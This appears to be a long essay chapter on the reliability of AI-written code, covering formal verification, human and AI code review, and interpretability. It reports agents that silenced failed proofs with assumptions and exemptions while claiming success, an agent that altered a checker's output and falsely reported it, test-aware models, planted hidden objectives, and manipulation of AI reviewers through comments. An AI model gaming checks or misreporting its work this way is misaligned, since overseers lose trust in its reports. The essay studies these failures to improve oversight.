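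Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it. They found 16. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in verification tools and two were in specifications. For example, one system, Verdi, deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

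IronFleet's implementation correctly ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If a bank had used the changed program, a payment request sent twice could have been counted twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug.

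One of the 11 faults is harder to classify because it was in verified code. Verdi could run out of memory and crash when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Nobody had proved anything about how much memory the function responsible would use.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, the part that the proofs mainly covered. In four comparable unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The pattern matches CompCert's, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

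A more recent case is lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib from Kim Morrison's experiment. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on it by a Claude agent. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 fuzzers ran the program 105 million times and found no memory faults in the verified code.

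They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's code for unpacking archives, which nobody had verified. The code didn't check the file size given in an archive, so a 156-byte file could make it request an impossible amount of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the ordinary software that supports every running Lean program, and it resembles the bug in binary search. To allocate *n* bytes of storage for a program, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can then write far more data than the space holds. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so any program that used this kind of storage may have been at risk, whether or not it had a proof.

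The proofs therefore covered neither fault. The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems account for only part of it, because Lean's design already rules out many memory errors.

### The operating system and the machine

A proof about a program also depends on the operating system. If the system lets one program overwrite another's memory, a proof about either program may no longer apply. The same can happen when the operating system works as designed but the proof relies on a mistaken assumption about it. Verdi's developers assumed that the system would write each log entry to disk completely or not at all. But a crash could leave a partial entry, and the server would then crash every time it tried to restart.

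The lowest layer a proof trusts is the hardware. If a memory cell changes a 0 to a 1, or a processor has a design error, any result can be wrong. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for the 123 libraries, remove the need to trust the compiler, but Keles points out that they still depend on formal models of the processor and of Linux. McCarthy accepted that machines sometimes fail, but thought programmers would be much better off if that were the usual reason programs went wrong.

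### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform on a physical machine. He distinguished between an algorithm, which is a logical structure, and a program, which causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way. People can prove things about logical structures, but they can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". His objection would apply even if people read the proofs, which De Millo and colleagues had said nobody would do.

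Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the literal claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program, including one on a real machine, meets a specification that is always true. However, this refutation relies on a specification that guarantees nothing.

The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), describes several other replies that accept that a proof can't give certainty about a machine. Bevier, Smith and Young wanted accurate predictions rather than mathematical certainty. They argued that engineers can model a computer down to its logic gates, where the mathematical description differs very little from the physical gate, and that anyone who rejected such models would have to reject physics too. Dobson and Randell thought that supporters had oversold verification,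 and that Fetzer had mistaken a proof, which is evidence that a program will work, for a complete explanation of why it must work.

Barwise thought the whole dispute came from confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about a model of a bridge applies to the steel bridge only as well as the model fits, but engineers still use such theorems. He thought models of computers fit better than most, because people built them and know how they work. He was much less confident about models of a computer's users and surroundings, where he thought many failures begin.

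McCarthy made a similar distinction with a program that directs aircraft to land. People can prove that the program gives each pilot the right instruction for the data it receives. Safe landing also depends on sensors, radios and pilots, so proving it would require a theory of how they behave.

Fetzer was arguing against a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of verification, that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley later complained that Barwise had quoted the claim without the words "in any given environment". With those words, Hoare's claim also depends on a trusted base.

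Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee that a running program will work. But his conclusion that verification is hardly worth pursuing doesn't follow, and the studies of CompCert and the distributed systems are good evidence against it. His argument also doesn't favor reading code over proving things about it, because a reader also reasons about a text and then trusts a machine to execute it.

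### Right answers that reveal a secret

Most proofs that a program functions correctly leave out how long it takes to run on a real machine. Suppose the program for a lock with an eight-digit code compares each attempt with the right code one digit at a time, stopping at the first mismatch. An attempt with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most ten tries for each digit, or 80 in all, instead of up to 100 million. The program still meets a specification that the lock must open for the right code and no other.

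A correct encryption routine can leak its key if its running time varies with secret data. In the Ada/SPARK project, Philipp had the agents run two tools that look for such variation, and treated any they found as a failure. These are tests, so they could miss a leak. Researchers can also make constant running time part of the specification, as in de Moura's encryption example, and Philipp's later paper mentions tools that rule out such leaks in compiled code up to a chosen limit. But such a proof needs a model of which operations take the same time on every input, and the routine may still leak if the processor doesn't match that model.

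### When an agent silences a failed proof

An agent can also add to the trusted base without telling anyone. In the Ada/SPARK project, an agent couldn't prove some of the obligations for an encryption scheme, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade such assumptions in the agents' instructions. The agent then did much the same thing by marking many parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban exemptions altogether, because some code, such as the part that connects to a network, needs them.

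Other researchers have had the same problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites a system called AlphaVerus, whose model learned to assume a contradiction, which let it prove any statement. The developers of another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12 per cent of its candidate proofs as unsafe.

A proof that depends on such an assumption may be valid, but it proves much less than it appears to. A tool can find these assumptions by searching for the few commands that introduce them, so nobody needs to understand the program to do this. But the tool then becomes part of the trusted base, and an agent may find a way around it.

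### A system that tries to trust nothing

Philipp's November 2026 paper describes a "zero trust" system, designed on the assumption that any agent or solver may be wrong or may cheat. The term comes from network security, where it means that no device gets access merely because of its location. Claude models wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

Solvers are hard to trust because of their negative answers. If a solver reports that a set of conditions has a solution, it can supply the solution for anyone to check. If it reports that there is none, there is nothing to look at. Philipp's system therefore accepts a negative answer only with a *certificate*, which here means a list of reasoning steps that a simple program can check. Take four conditions on two statements, *x* and *y*:

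1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

If *x* is false, condition 1 requires *y* to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. Condition 3 then requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so no solution exists. The certificate lists which conditions to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search.

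For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one written and proved correct in the proof language Isabelle and a faster one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Separate agents worked on each, though those who wrote the Rust checker could read the Isabelle specifications and proofs. After review, Philipp froze the specifications so that the agents implementing them couldn't change them. Each program comes with a list of everything its users still have to trust, and a tool compares the assumptions in the code with that list.

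Verus relied on 3,726 answers from z3 to verify 20 programs, including the fast checkers themselves. The system certified all of the answers, 3,710 with both checkers and 16 with a separate method that has only one checker. It also confirmed that Verus had done the last step of its translation correctly each time. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus's original run. The other 17 programs were small examples, some of them written to explore what Verus can do, so this result doesn't predict how well the method would cover other people's code.

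Philipp found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a certificate that contained no reasoning, and so confirmed that conditions 1 and 3 above have no solution, although both hold whenever *y* is true. Another read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it treated 010 as 8. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw a condition. Given the condition that *x* is 1, a command to withdraw it, and then the condition that *x* is 2, Sundance reported a contradiction. Its proof was valid, but for a problem that still included the withdrawn condition. Philipp's checkers for Verus avoid this by reading the original problem themselves.

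### Leaks in the process

Philipp then attacked the system with deliberate faults. All 44 attacks on a proof checker or on the translation step failed, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the rules and tools meant to stop the agents from cheating succeeded. For example, agents couldn't change a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could with ordinary system commands. All seven worthless tests, such as one that compared a file with itself, also passed.

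The most serious gap was in how a checker reports its result. An early version with its "accept" and "reject" endings swapped passed verification, then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover which ending runs, but not the few lines that print the message. An attacking agent changed those lines and claimed in its report that it had created nothing.

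Philipp repaired the gaps, and all the attacks then failed, but this shows only that the repairs stop those attacks. The protective tools still run with the same permissions as the agents, so an agent could disable them. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which may make the same mistake when it writes and when it reviews. The description of Verus's translation step needed six independent reviews, and four of them found serious errors after the agents' own checks had reported complete success.

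### How far a small trusted base answers the sceptic

People who read code and people who prove things about it rely on much of the same trusted base. Both need a working processor and operating system, and a deliberately altered compiler could undermine a reading of the source code as easily as a proof about it. These shared layers are no reason to prefer reading, and millions of people test them every day by using their computers. The parts that only a proof needs, such as solvers, translations and formal models, have far fewer users to discover their faults.

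The amount of code that has to be trusted is also an imperfect guide to risk. In Philipp's system, the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code, and a person has to review only about 5,100 lines of specification. But users also have to trust roughly 8,500 unreviewed lines that read input and report results, as well as Isabelle, part of Verus and several compilers. The faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly in layers of only a few hundred lines.

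A sceptic can therefore reasonably ask for a list of what a proof takes on trust, and what anyone has done to check each item. If the list is short, checking it is manageable. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the trusted parts, especially where they meet verified code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. People can also insist that the trusted parts stay readable, even if the program they support is not.

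## Can inspection by people or machines find what the checks miss?

A payment ledger could process ten million payments correctly and still contain an instruction to skip the balance check for one specific 16-digit payment reference. The instruction may be there by accident, for example because an agent added it as a shortcut for a trial run and never removed it, or somebody may have put it there on purpose. There are 10¹⁶ possible references, so a million random tests have a one-in-ten-billion chance of including the right one. As with the absolute-value function, the 3/*n* bound offers no protection against someone who knows which input to use.

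Measuring which lines the tests run can help. If the exception has a line of its own, the tests will almost certainly never reach it, so it will show up as unrun and somebody can ask what it is for. But hidden behaviour doesn't always have its own line. The absolute-value function has no separate code for the lowest number, the one it gets wrong.

### Which proofs rule out hidden behaviour

A proof that the ledger never crashes would not rule out the exception, because the program makes the forbidden payment without crashing. Most of the theorems about the 123 libraries are of this kind. A proof of full functional correctness would rule it out, if the specification determines the result of every payment. That proof would have to cover the special reference, and it would fail there because the contract requires a refusal and the program pays.

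The specification also has to limit what else the program does. A ledger program could calculate every balance correctly and also send a copy of each one to a stranger, and the proof would still succeed if the specification mentioned only the balances.

Another kind of proof shows that secret data cannot affect anything an outsider sees. Let *p* be the input that outsiders may know, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be any two possible values of the secret. The program keeps the secret if, for every *p*,

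output(*p*, *s*₁) = output(*p*, *s*₂)

where "output" means everything the outsider can observe. Someone who sees the same thing whatever the secret is can't learn anything about it. Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*. The ledger that writes to a stranger doesn't have it, because its messages change when the balances change.

Noninterference is too strict for many programs. A login page has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so every attempt reveals a little about the password. Developers have to list the exceptions they will allow, and the proof doesn't show whether those exceptions are sensible. Noninterference also wouldn't rule out the special payment reference, which lets someone overspend without revealing anything.

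### Thompson's compiler

Someone reading the ledger's source code might well notice the exception, since a lone 16-digit number in a payment rule looks odd. But reading the source helps only if the running program matches it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why inspection might not find what the checks miss. He described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The password program's source code is clean, so reading it reveals nothing. Reading the compiler's source may not help either, because compilers are usually compiled by earlier versions of themselves, and Thompson showed that an altered version can pass the alteration on to a new one whose source is clean. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create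 yourself."

One partial defence, proposed by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler, is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, and then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should be identical to the one it produces from its own source. An attacker would have to alter both compilers in matching ways to avoid detection. Another partial defence is a proof about the compiled program, like Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal. This avoids the problem for the properties it covers, although the proof checker must also be compiled and could be compromised in the same way.

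Thompson's argument is a reason not to rely on source code, whether a person or a machine reads it. But it doesn't justify leaving code unread, because most faults and back doors are presumably in the source, where a reader has a chance of finding them.

### What human reviewers find

Human reviewers are less likely to find security flaws than many programmers would expect. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws of three common types. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

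Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most were professional developers, and 105 had at least three years' experience. The change was under 150 lines long and contained one of two planted flaws. One flaw let an attacker take over a database query by typing part of a command into a form, a well-known attack. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money for them.

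After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a security flaw, but not what kind, and let them look again. Some found it the second time, but 60 of the 146 (41 per cent) never did. Participants found the textbook flaw much more often than the negative-holidays flaw, although both come from failing to check an input.

The same group then tested whether reviewers were missing flaws because they weren't thinking about security. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 participants review code and assume it had passed all its tests, so any flaw they found would be one the tests had missed. Participants who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the planted flaws. Giving them a checklist as well brought no significant further improvement, even when it was written for the flaws in that code.

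These results weaken the argument that readers notice faults nobody thought to specify. They sometimes do, but they mostly find the kind of fault they are looking for, much as a proof finds violations of a stated property. Still, telling readers to "look for security problems" helped a great deal, even though that instruction is far vaguer than a formal specification.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects that found fewer security bugs where there was more review, and a study of Chromium with opposite results. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that faults in AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects lasted longer and spread to more files where human review was shallow. Teams that review carelessly may be careless in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference.

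People may also read AI-written code less critically. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trusted AI-written code too much, skipped careful review and rated it more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. The code in the two planted-flaw experiments was all readable, and detection rates would presumably be much lower for code that a competent person can't follow.

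### What AI reviewers find

Amro and Alalfi (September 2025) reported in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that an AI reviewer frequently missed serious, well-known types of security flaw and commented mainly on style and spelling. AI reviewers have improved very quickly since then.

The best recent measurement is CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each bug to the change that introduced it. An AI agent then received the project as it stood at that moment, with all later history deleted, and reviewed the change without being told that it contained a bug. Three other models judged whether any of the agent's first five comments identified the bug.

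In half of the 1,000 tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug had got through and someone reported it later. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs in the first group and 64.2 per cent in the second, an average of 71.9 per cent. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had averaged 47.7 per cent, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

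The 64.2 per cent is the most relevant figure here, because those bugs had slipped past whatever review and testing the projects did. It is strong evidence that machine inspection can find bugs the usual checks miss. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Bugs that nobody has noticed are probably harder to find, so an AI reviewer probably finds less than 64 per cent of all the bugs that get through.

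Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50 per cent of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together caught 82.1 per cent. The first figure is 50 per cent because they chose half the bugs for the benchmark from those that reviewers had caught. The second is the average of the 100 per cent that people caught in that half, by definition, and the 64.2 per cent that the agent caught in the other. They did find that people were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at spotting severe bugs.

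Agents did worse on large changes. When the size of a change rose by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of finding the bug fell by about 41 per cent. A 72 per cent chance of finding a bug would drop to about 60 per cent in the larger change. Agents also struggled when the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines and they needed to know how the rest of the project worked. On two very large private codebases, detection fell by as much as 25.5 per cent, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

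Some agents failed in ways a person might, by accepting misleading comments in the code or a developer's misleading description of the change. Agents spent most of their time reading and searching and seldom ran the program. Opus 5 ran it in fewer than one step in ten. An agent reviewing the one-line absolute-value function could find out whether it was wrong by running it on the lowest number.

An AI review doesn't necessarily make the human reviewer better. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to focus on the code the AI had commented on. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

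### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible security flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one of the flaws they found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. Accepting a forged certificate doesn't make a program crash, so a proof that the library never crashes could have succeeded with the flaw still in place.

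The 94.2 per cent measures false alarms, not missed flaws. If a library contains 100 flaws and a model reports ten, all of them real, the model scores 100 per cent despite missing 90. CRBugBench measures missed bugs but not false alarms, because it doesn't check whether an agent's other comments were correct.

The figure may be too favourable even as a measure of false alarms. The firms could check only about a sixth of the findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, warned that the findings checked by May were unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sends out the most convincing or most serious findings first, the rest may contain more mistakes. A finding also counts as confirmed if somebody had already reported it or if the project's maintainers decide it isn't worth fixing.

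The models were less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that its model Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Help Net Security describes a case in which the model gave its top rating to a flaw that an attacker could exploit only after obtaining a privileged internal credential, and the maintainers rated it low. Source code often doesn't show who will be able to reach a program once it is in use.

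Indirect evidence suggests that AI reviewers can miss many flaws. Mozilla found 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions of a mature browser are unlikely to have introduced so many new flaws, so most were probably already there when Mozilla used the earlier model. If so, one AI model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that a newer model, which attackers can also use, will find none.

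### When the reviewer shares the writer's mistakes

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether AI models notice security flaws in their own code. It used 89 AI-written programs, each with a flaw that a solver had proved was real. The researchers asked each model for a security review of the programs it had written, and the models recognised the flaw in 70 of the 89 (78.7 per cent).

That result is encouraging. On review, the models could often recognise mistakes they had failed to avoid while writing, so a second look by the same model is well worth having. But every program in the test was faulty, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent. And for a team with no other reviewer, the 21.3 per cent of faulty programs that the models missed matter most.

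*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, concedes that related models may share blind spots. It also says that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a model may approve it without comment. As a remedy, it proposes that several agents, preferably based on different models, review each change and that all of them must agree before anyone uses it.

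Adding reviewers helps more when they miss different faults. If each reviewer misses 21.3 per cent of the faults independently, three together would miss 0.213³, or about 1 per cent. If they all miss the same faults, three reviewers are no better than one. The several ways of combining agents that Yang and colleagues tried raised bug detection by at most 4.7 per cent, at 5.55 times the cost. Instructing a single agent to explore more widely did slightly better for only 10 per cent more money. The small gain from extra agents suggests that they mostly missed the same bugs, just as programs written by different agents often failed on the same inputs. The limit of five comments may also partly explain the small gain, since a combined review has to leave out more findings.

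Code may also contain text intended to manipulate an AI reviewer into approving the change, an attack that doesn't affect human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* calls this a new kind of threat with no complete defence. Tests and proof checkers are immune because they don't interpret comments.

### Reading the model instead of the program

Even if nobody can follow a program, researchers might still learn something about it from the model that wrote it. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. While a model writes, it represents each chunk of text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can look for patterns in the activations that indicate whether the model represents the code as faulty or is trying to deceive the person who asked for it.

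One approach is to train a simple classifier on activations from many cases where the answer is known, such as honest code and code that a model wrote under instructions to cheat. The classifier can then run while the model writes new code. Another approach translates the activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first describes activations in English, and the second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The description can still be false, because the training rewards only the reconstruction, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

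They used the technique when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. This matters for code because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on whether auditors can find something hidden in a model. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, which was to do whatever it predicted the automatic scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need any. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could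 only converse with the model, did not.

This result was encouraging, but it involved only one model, and the successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so it is hard to say which made the difference. Agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation tool have since succeeded in a similar investigation without the training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings of texts for the model to continue.

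Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some models and not with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it and had been given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from examples. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The investigator was a small model, so a better one might get more out of the same tools. But it had also been told that there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses, and a company checking its coding agent has neither advantage.

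Both leading interpretability groups have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The need for interpretability is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic already uses production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

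That reliability is hard to reach when harmful changes are rare. Suppose agents make a million changes to a company's code, 100 of them deliberately harmful, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful changes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 90 harmful changes and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and somebody will have to check every alarm by examining code that people may not be able to read.

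### An honest writer can still be wrong

Even a perfect monitor of a model's activations would give evidence about the model that wrote the program, not about the program itself. A model asked for an absolute-value function could write the usual one-line version in good faith, without accounting for the lowest number, on which that version fails. Nothing in its activations would suggest deception, and it might represent the faulty code as correct.

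The faults in earlier experiments mostly look unintentional. Many of the coding agents that wrote the missile-interceptor program calculated the wrong circle, and the agent that built SSH swapped two values. The models in *Broken by Default* could often recognise flaws in their own code when asked, but had written them anyway. If a model doesn't apply what it knows while writing, a monitor that watches it write may find no sign of doubt. It might work better to have the model review the finished code and to monitor that review.

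The program may also contain things that the monitored model didn't write, such as libraries it downloaded or faults the compiler added. The monitor would miss Thompson's back door, for example, because the compiler inserts it.

A monitor is more useful when it raises an alarm than when it doesn't. If it indicates that an agent was trying to deceive its users, a company has good reason not to deploy the code until somebody has investigated, even if the code passed every test. The company also has reason to recheck everything else the agent wrote. It could worry less about the agent's motives if it had a proof of full functional correctness, but few programs have one. Evidence about the agent is therefore most valuable for the properties that nobody has specified, which an agent that wanted to cause harm would presumably look for.

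### Training models to write readable code

Developers can also try to keep code readable from the start. Some follow rules such as Robert Martin's limits on the length and complexity of functions. AI companies could reward models during training for writing code that people can follow.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried something similar with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. They also trained the larger model in a "sneaky" role, rewarding it for wrong solutions that fooled the small model, and trained the small model on both kinds of solution.

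As training progressed, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training a model to satisfy a reader can therefore make its work clearer or merely more convincing, depending on what the training rewards. The model also ended up less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

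The experiment used school mathematics problems, which take a few lines to solve, so it is weak evidence of how large the tax would be for a 100,000-line program. Readable code can also be slower, because the fastest version of a program is often the hardest to follow. De Moura's method of keeping a simple version and proving that the fast one is equivalent would avoid much of that slowdown, at least where people can write the simple version.

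AI reviewers should benefit from readable code too, since they miss more bugs in large changes and in changes that mix several kinds of work. If an agent split its work into small, separate changes, both people and AI reviewers could check it more easily. Developers can measure whether the result is readable enough by planting a few faults in the code, as Braz and colleagues did, and counting how many a person finds in an hour.

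## Who can repair code that nobody understands?

In July 2026 Microsoft installed a fix on the gateway servers in front of its online office services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before Outlook went down for most of a day in November, according to Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but any program can fail this way. Software stays in use for years while its load, its data and the systems around it change. Checks made on release day can't cover all of those changes, so somebody eventually has to repair the software.

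### Ten minutes every seven weeks

Suppose a payment ledger has passed all its tests, but nobody has proved that it charges each request only once. If a phone sends a request twice, the ledger should ignore the second copy. It records when the first copy arrived, in milliseconds since the program started, adds ten minutes to get a deadline, and ignores any further copy that arrives before then.

The ledger stores these times as 32-bit numbers that run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then start again, which happens every 49.7 days. In the last ten minutes before the count restarts, adding 600,000 milliseconds takes the deadline past the limit, so it wraps round to a small number. The deadline then seems to have passed, and the ledger charges customers twice. It works properly again once the count restarts. The tests never found this because none ran for seven weeks.

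First, somebody has to notice the fault. A monitor that compares the number of charges with the number of distinct requests could raise an alarm within minutes, and its designer wouldn't need to understand the ledger's code. If nobody thought to compare those numbers, the first sign will be complaints.

The team then has to locate the fault. Rerunning the night's requests on a fresh copy would mislead them, because the copy's clock starts at 0 and so the copy handles every request correctly. An engineer who knew that the ledger counts time from its own start might suspect the clock immediately. An agent might also find the fault by searching the code, even if no person could follow it.

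Restarting the ledger would stop the double charges, but the fault would return in seven weeks. The team needs an explanation to prevent that and to work out which customers to refund. If an agent supplies one, they can check it without reading the code. They set the clock on a copy of the ledger to five minutes before the limit, send the same request twice and see whether the copy charges twice. Defenders of unread code have a good argument here, because people can test an explanation by what it predicts. However, a correct prediction doesn't rule out a second cause.

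The change is small, and an agent could easily write it. The ledger should subtract the first arrival time from the current time and check whether the result is under ten minutes, which works even if the clock has restarted in between. The last step is to recheck everything, with a new test that starts the clock near its limit. Machines do this step best, but they will detect damage only to behaviour that somebody has specified or tested.

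### When the cause lies outside the specification

In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that formal specifications make failures easier to diagnose, because "you know exactly which assumption failed". An agent with a formal specification could also replace the ledger's faulty part and prove that the new one charges each request once. Nobody would have to know how either version worked, which answers much of Naur's worry about programs that outlive the people who understood them.

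This works if the faulty part has a correct contract, but many failures start elsewhere. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database service spread through its cloud business, AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, describes the cause as a race condition, where the result depends on the order in which processes finish. The race condition was in the automation that manages network addresses, and it erased the address that programs in one region used to reach the database. Hall stresses that the published cause was an automation defect, not AI-written code.

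Rewriting the code that stores and retrieves data wouldn't have helped, because that code wasn't at fault. A missing check explains the failure better than the lack of a reader does. Someone reading either process alone could easily have found nothing wrong, and a test or proof would have had to cover the processes running together. A missing check also seems to explain Microsoft's outage, since a test under the right load would have exposed the bug. Woodruff believes that people wrote and reviewed the software behind that outage in the traditional way, which would mean that the reviewers missed the bug too.

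De Moura's claim about failed assumptions therefore holds only for assumptions that somebody wrote down. The two outages show that conventional software also fails in ways its owners didn't foresee, but they don't show whether AI-written changes fail more often. The experiment that produced Anthropic's C compiler is the best source for a detailed account of AI-written changes breaking a program.

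### A compiler that was hard to extend

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the collections Carlini tried, including one designed to stress-test GCC, a long-established compiler.

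The agents easily divided up hundreds of small failing tests, but compiling Linux was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the selection. If it failed, the agents could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the number of files under test each time would reduce 1,000 files to one in ten rounds, although some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined.

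This is an impressive way to locate a fault without understanding the program, but it depended on GCC, a trusted program that could do the same job one file at a time. A company with a unique payroll system has no comparable program unless it has kept an older version that still works.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding automatic tests that blocked any change that damaged something that had worked before. The tests supplied a missing check but didn't solve everything. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, with only partial success, and reported that "new features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality". The agents also never managed to write the part that generates the 16-bit code needed to start Linux on x86 processors. Their attempts produced over 60 kilobytes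 of code where Linux allows 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls it a competent textbook design of the sort a strong undergraduate team might build, with very good design documents. But several choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he didn't expect the compiler to work well far beyond them. De Moura makes the same criticism more harshly. Lattner also sees "big open questions" about who will maintain all the software that AI makes so easy to write.

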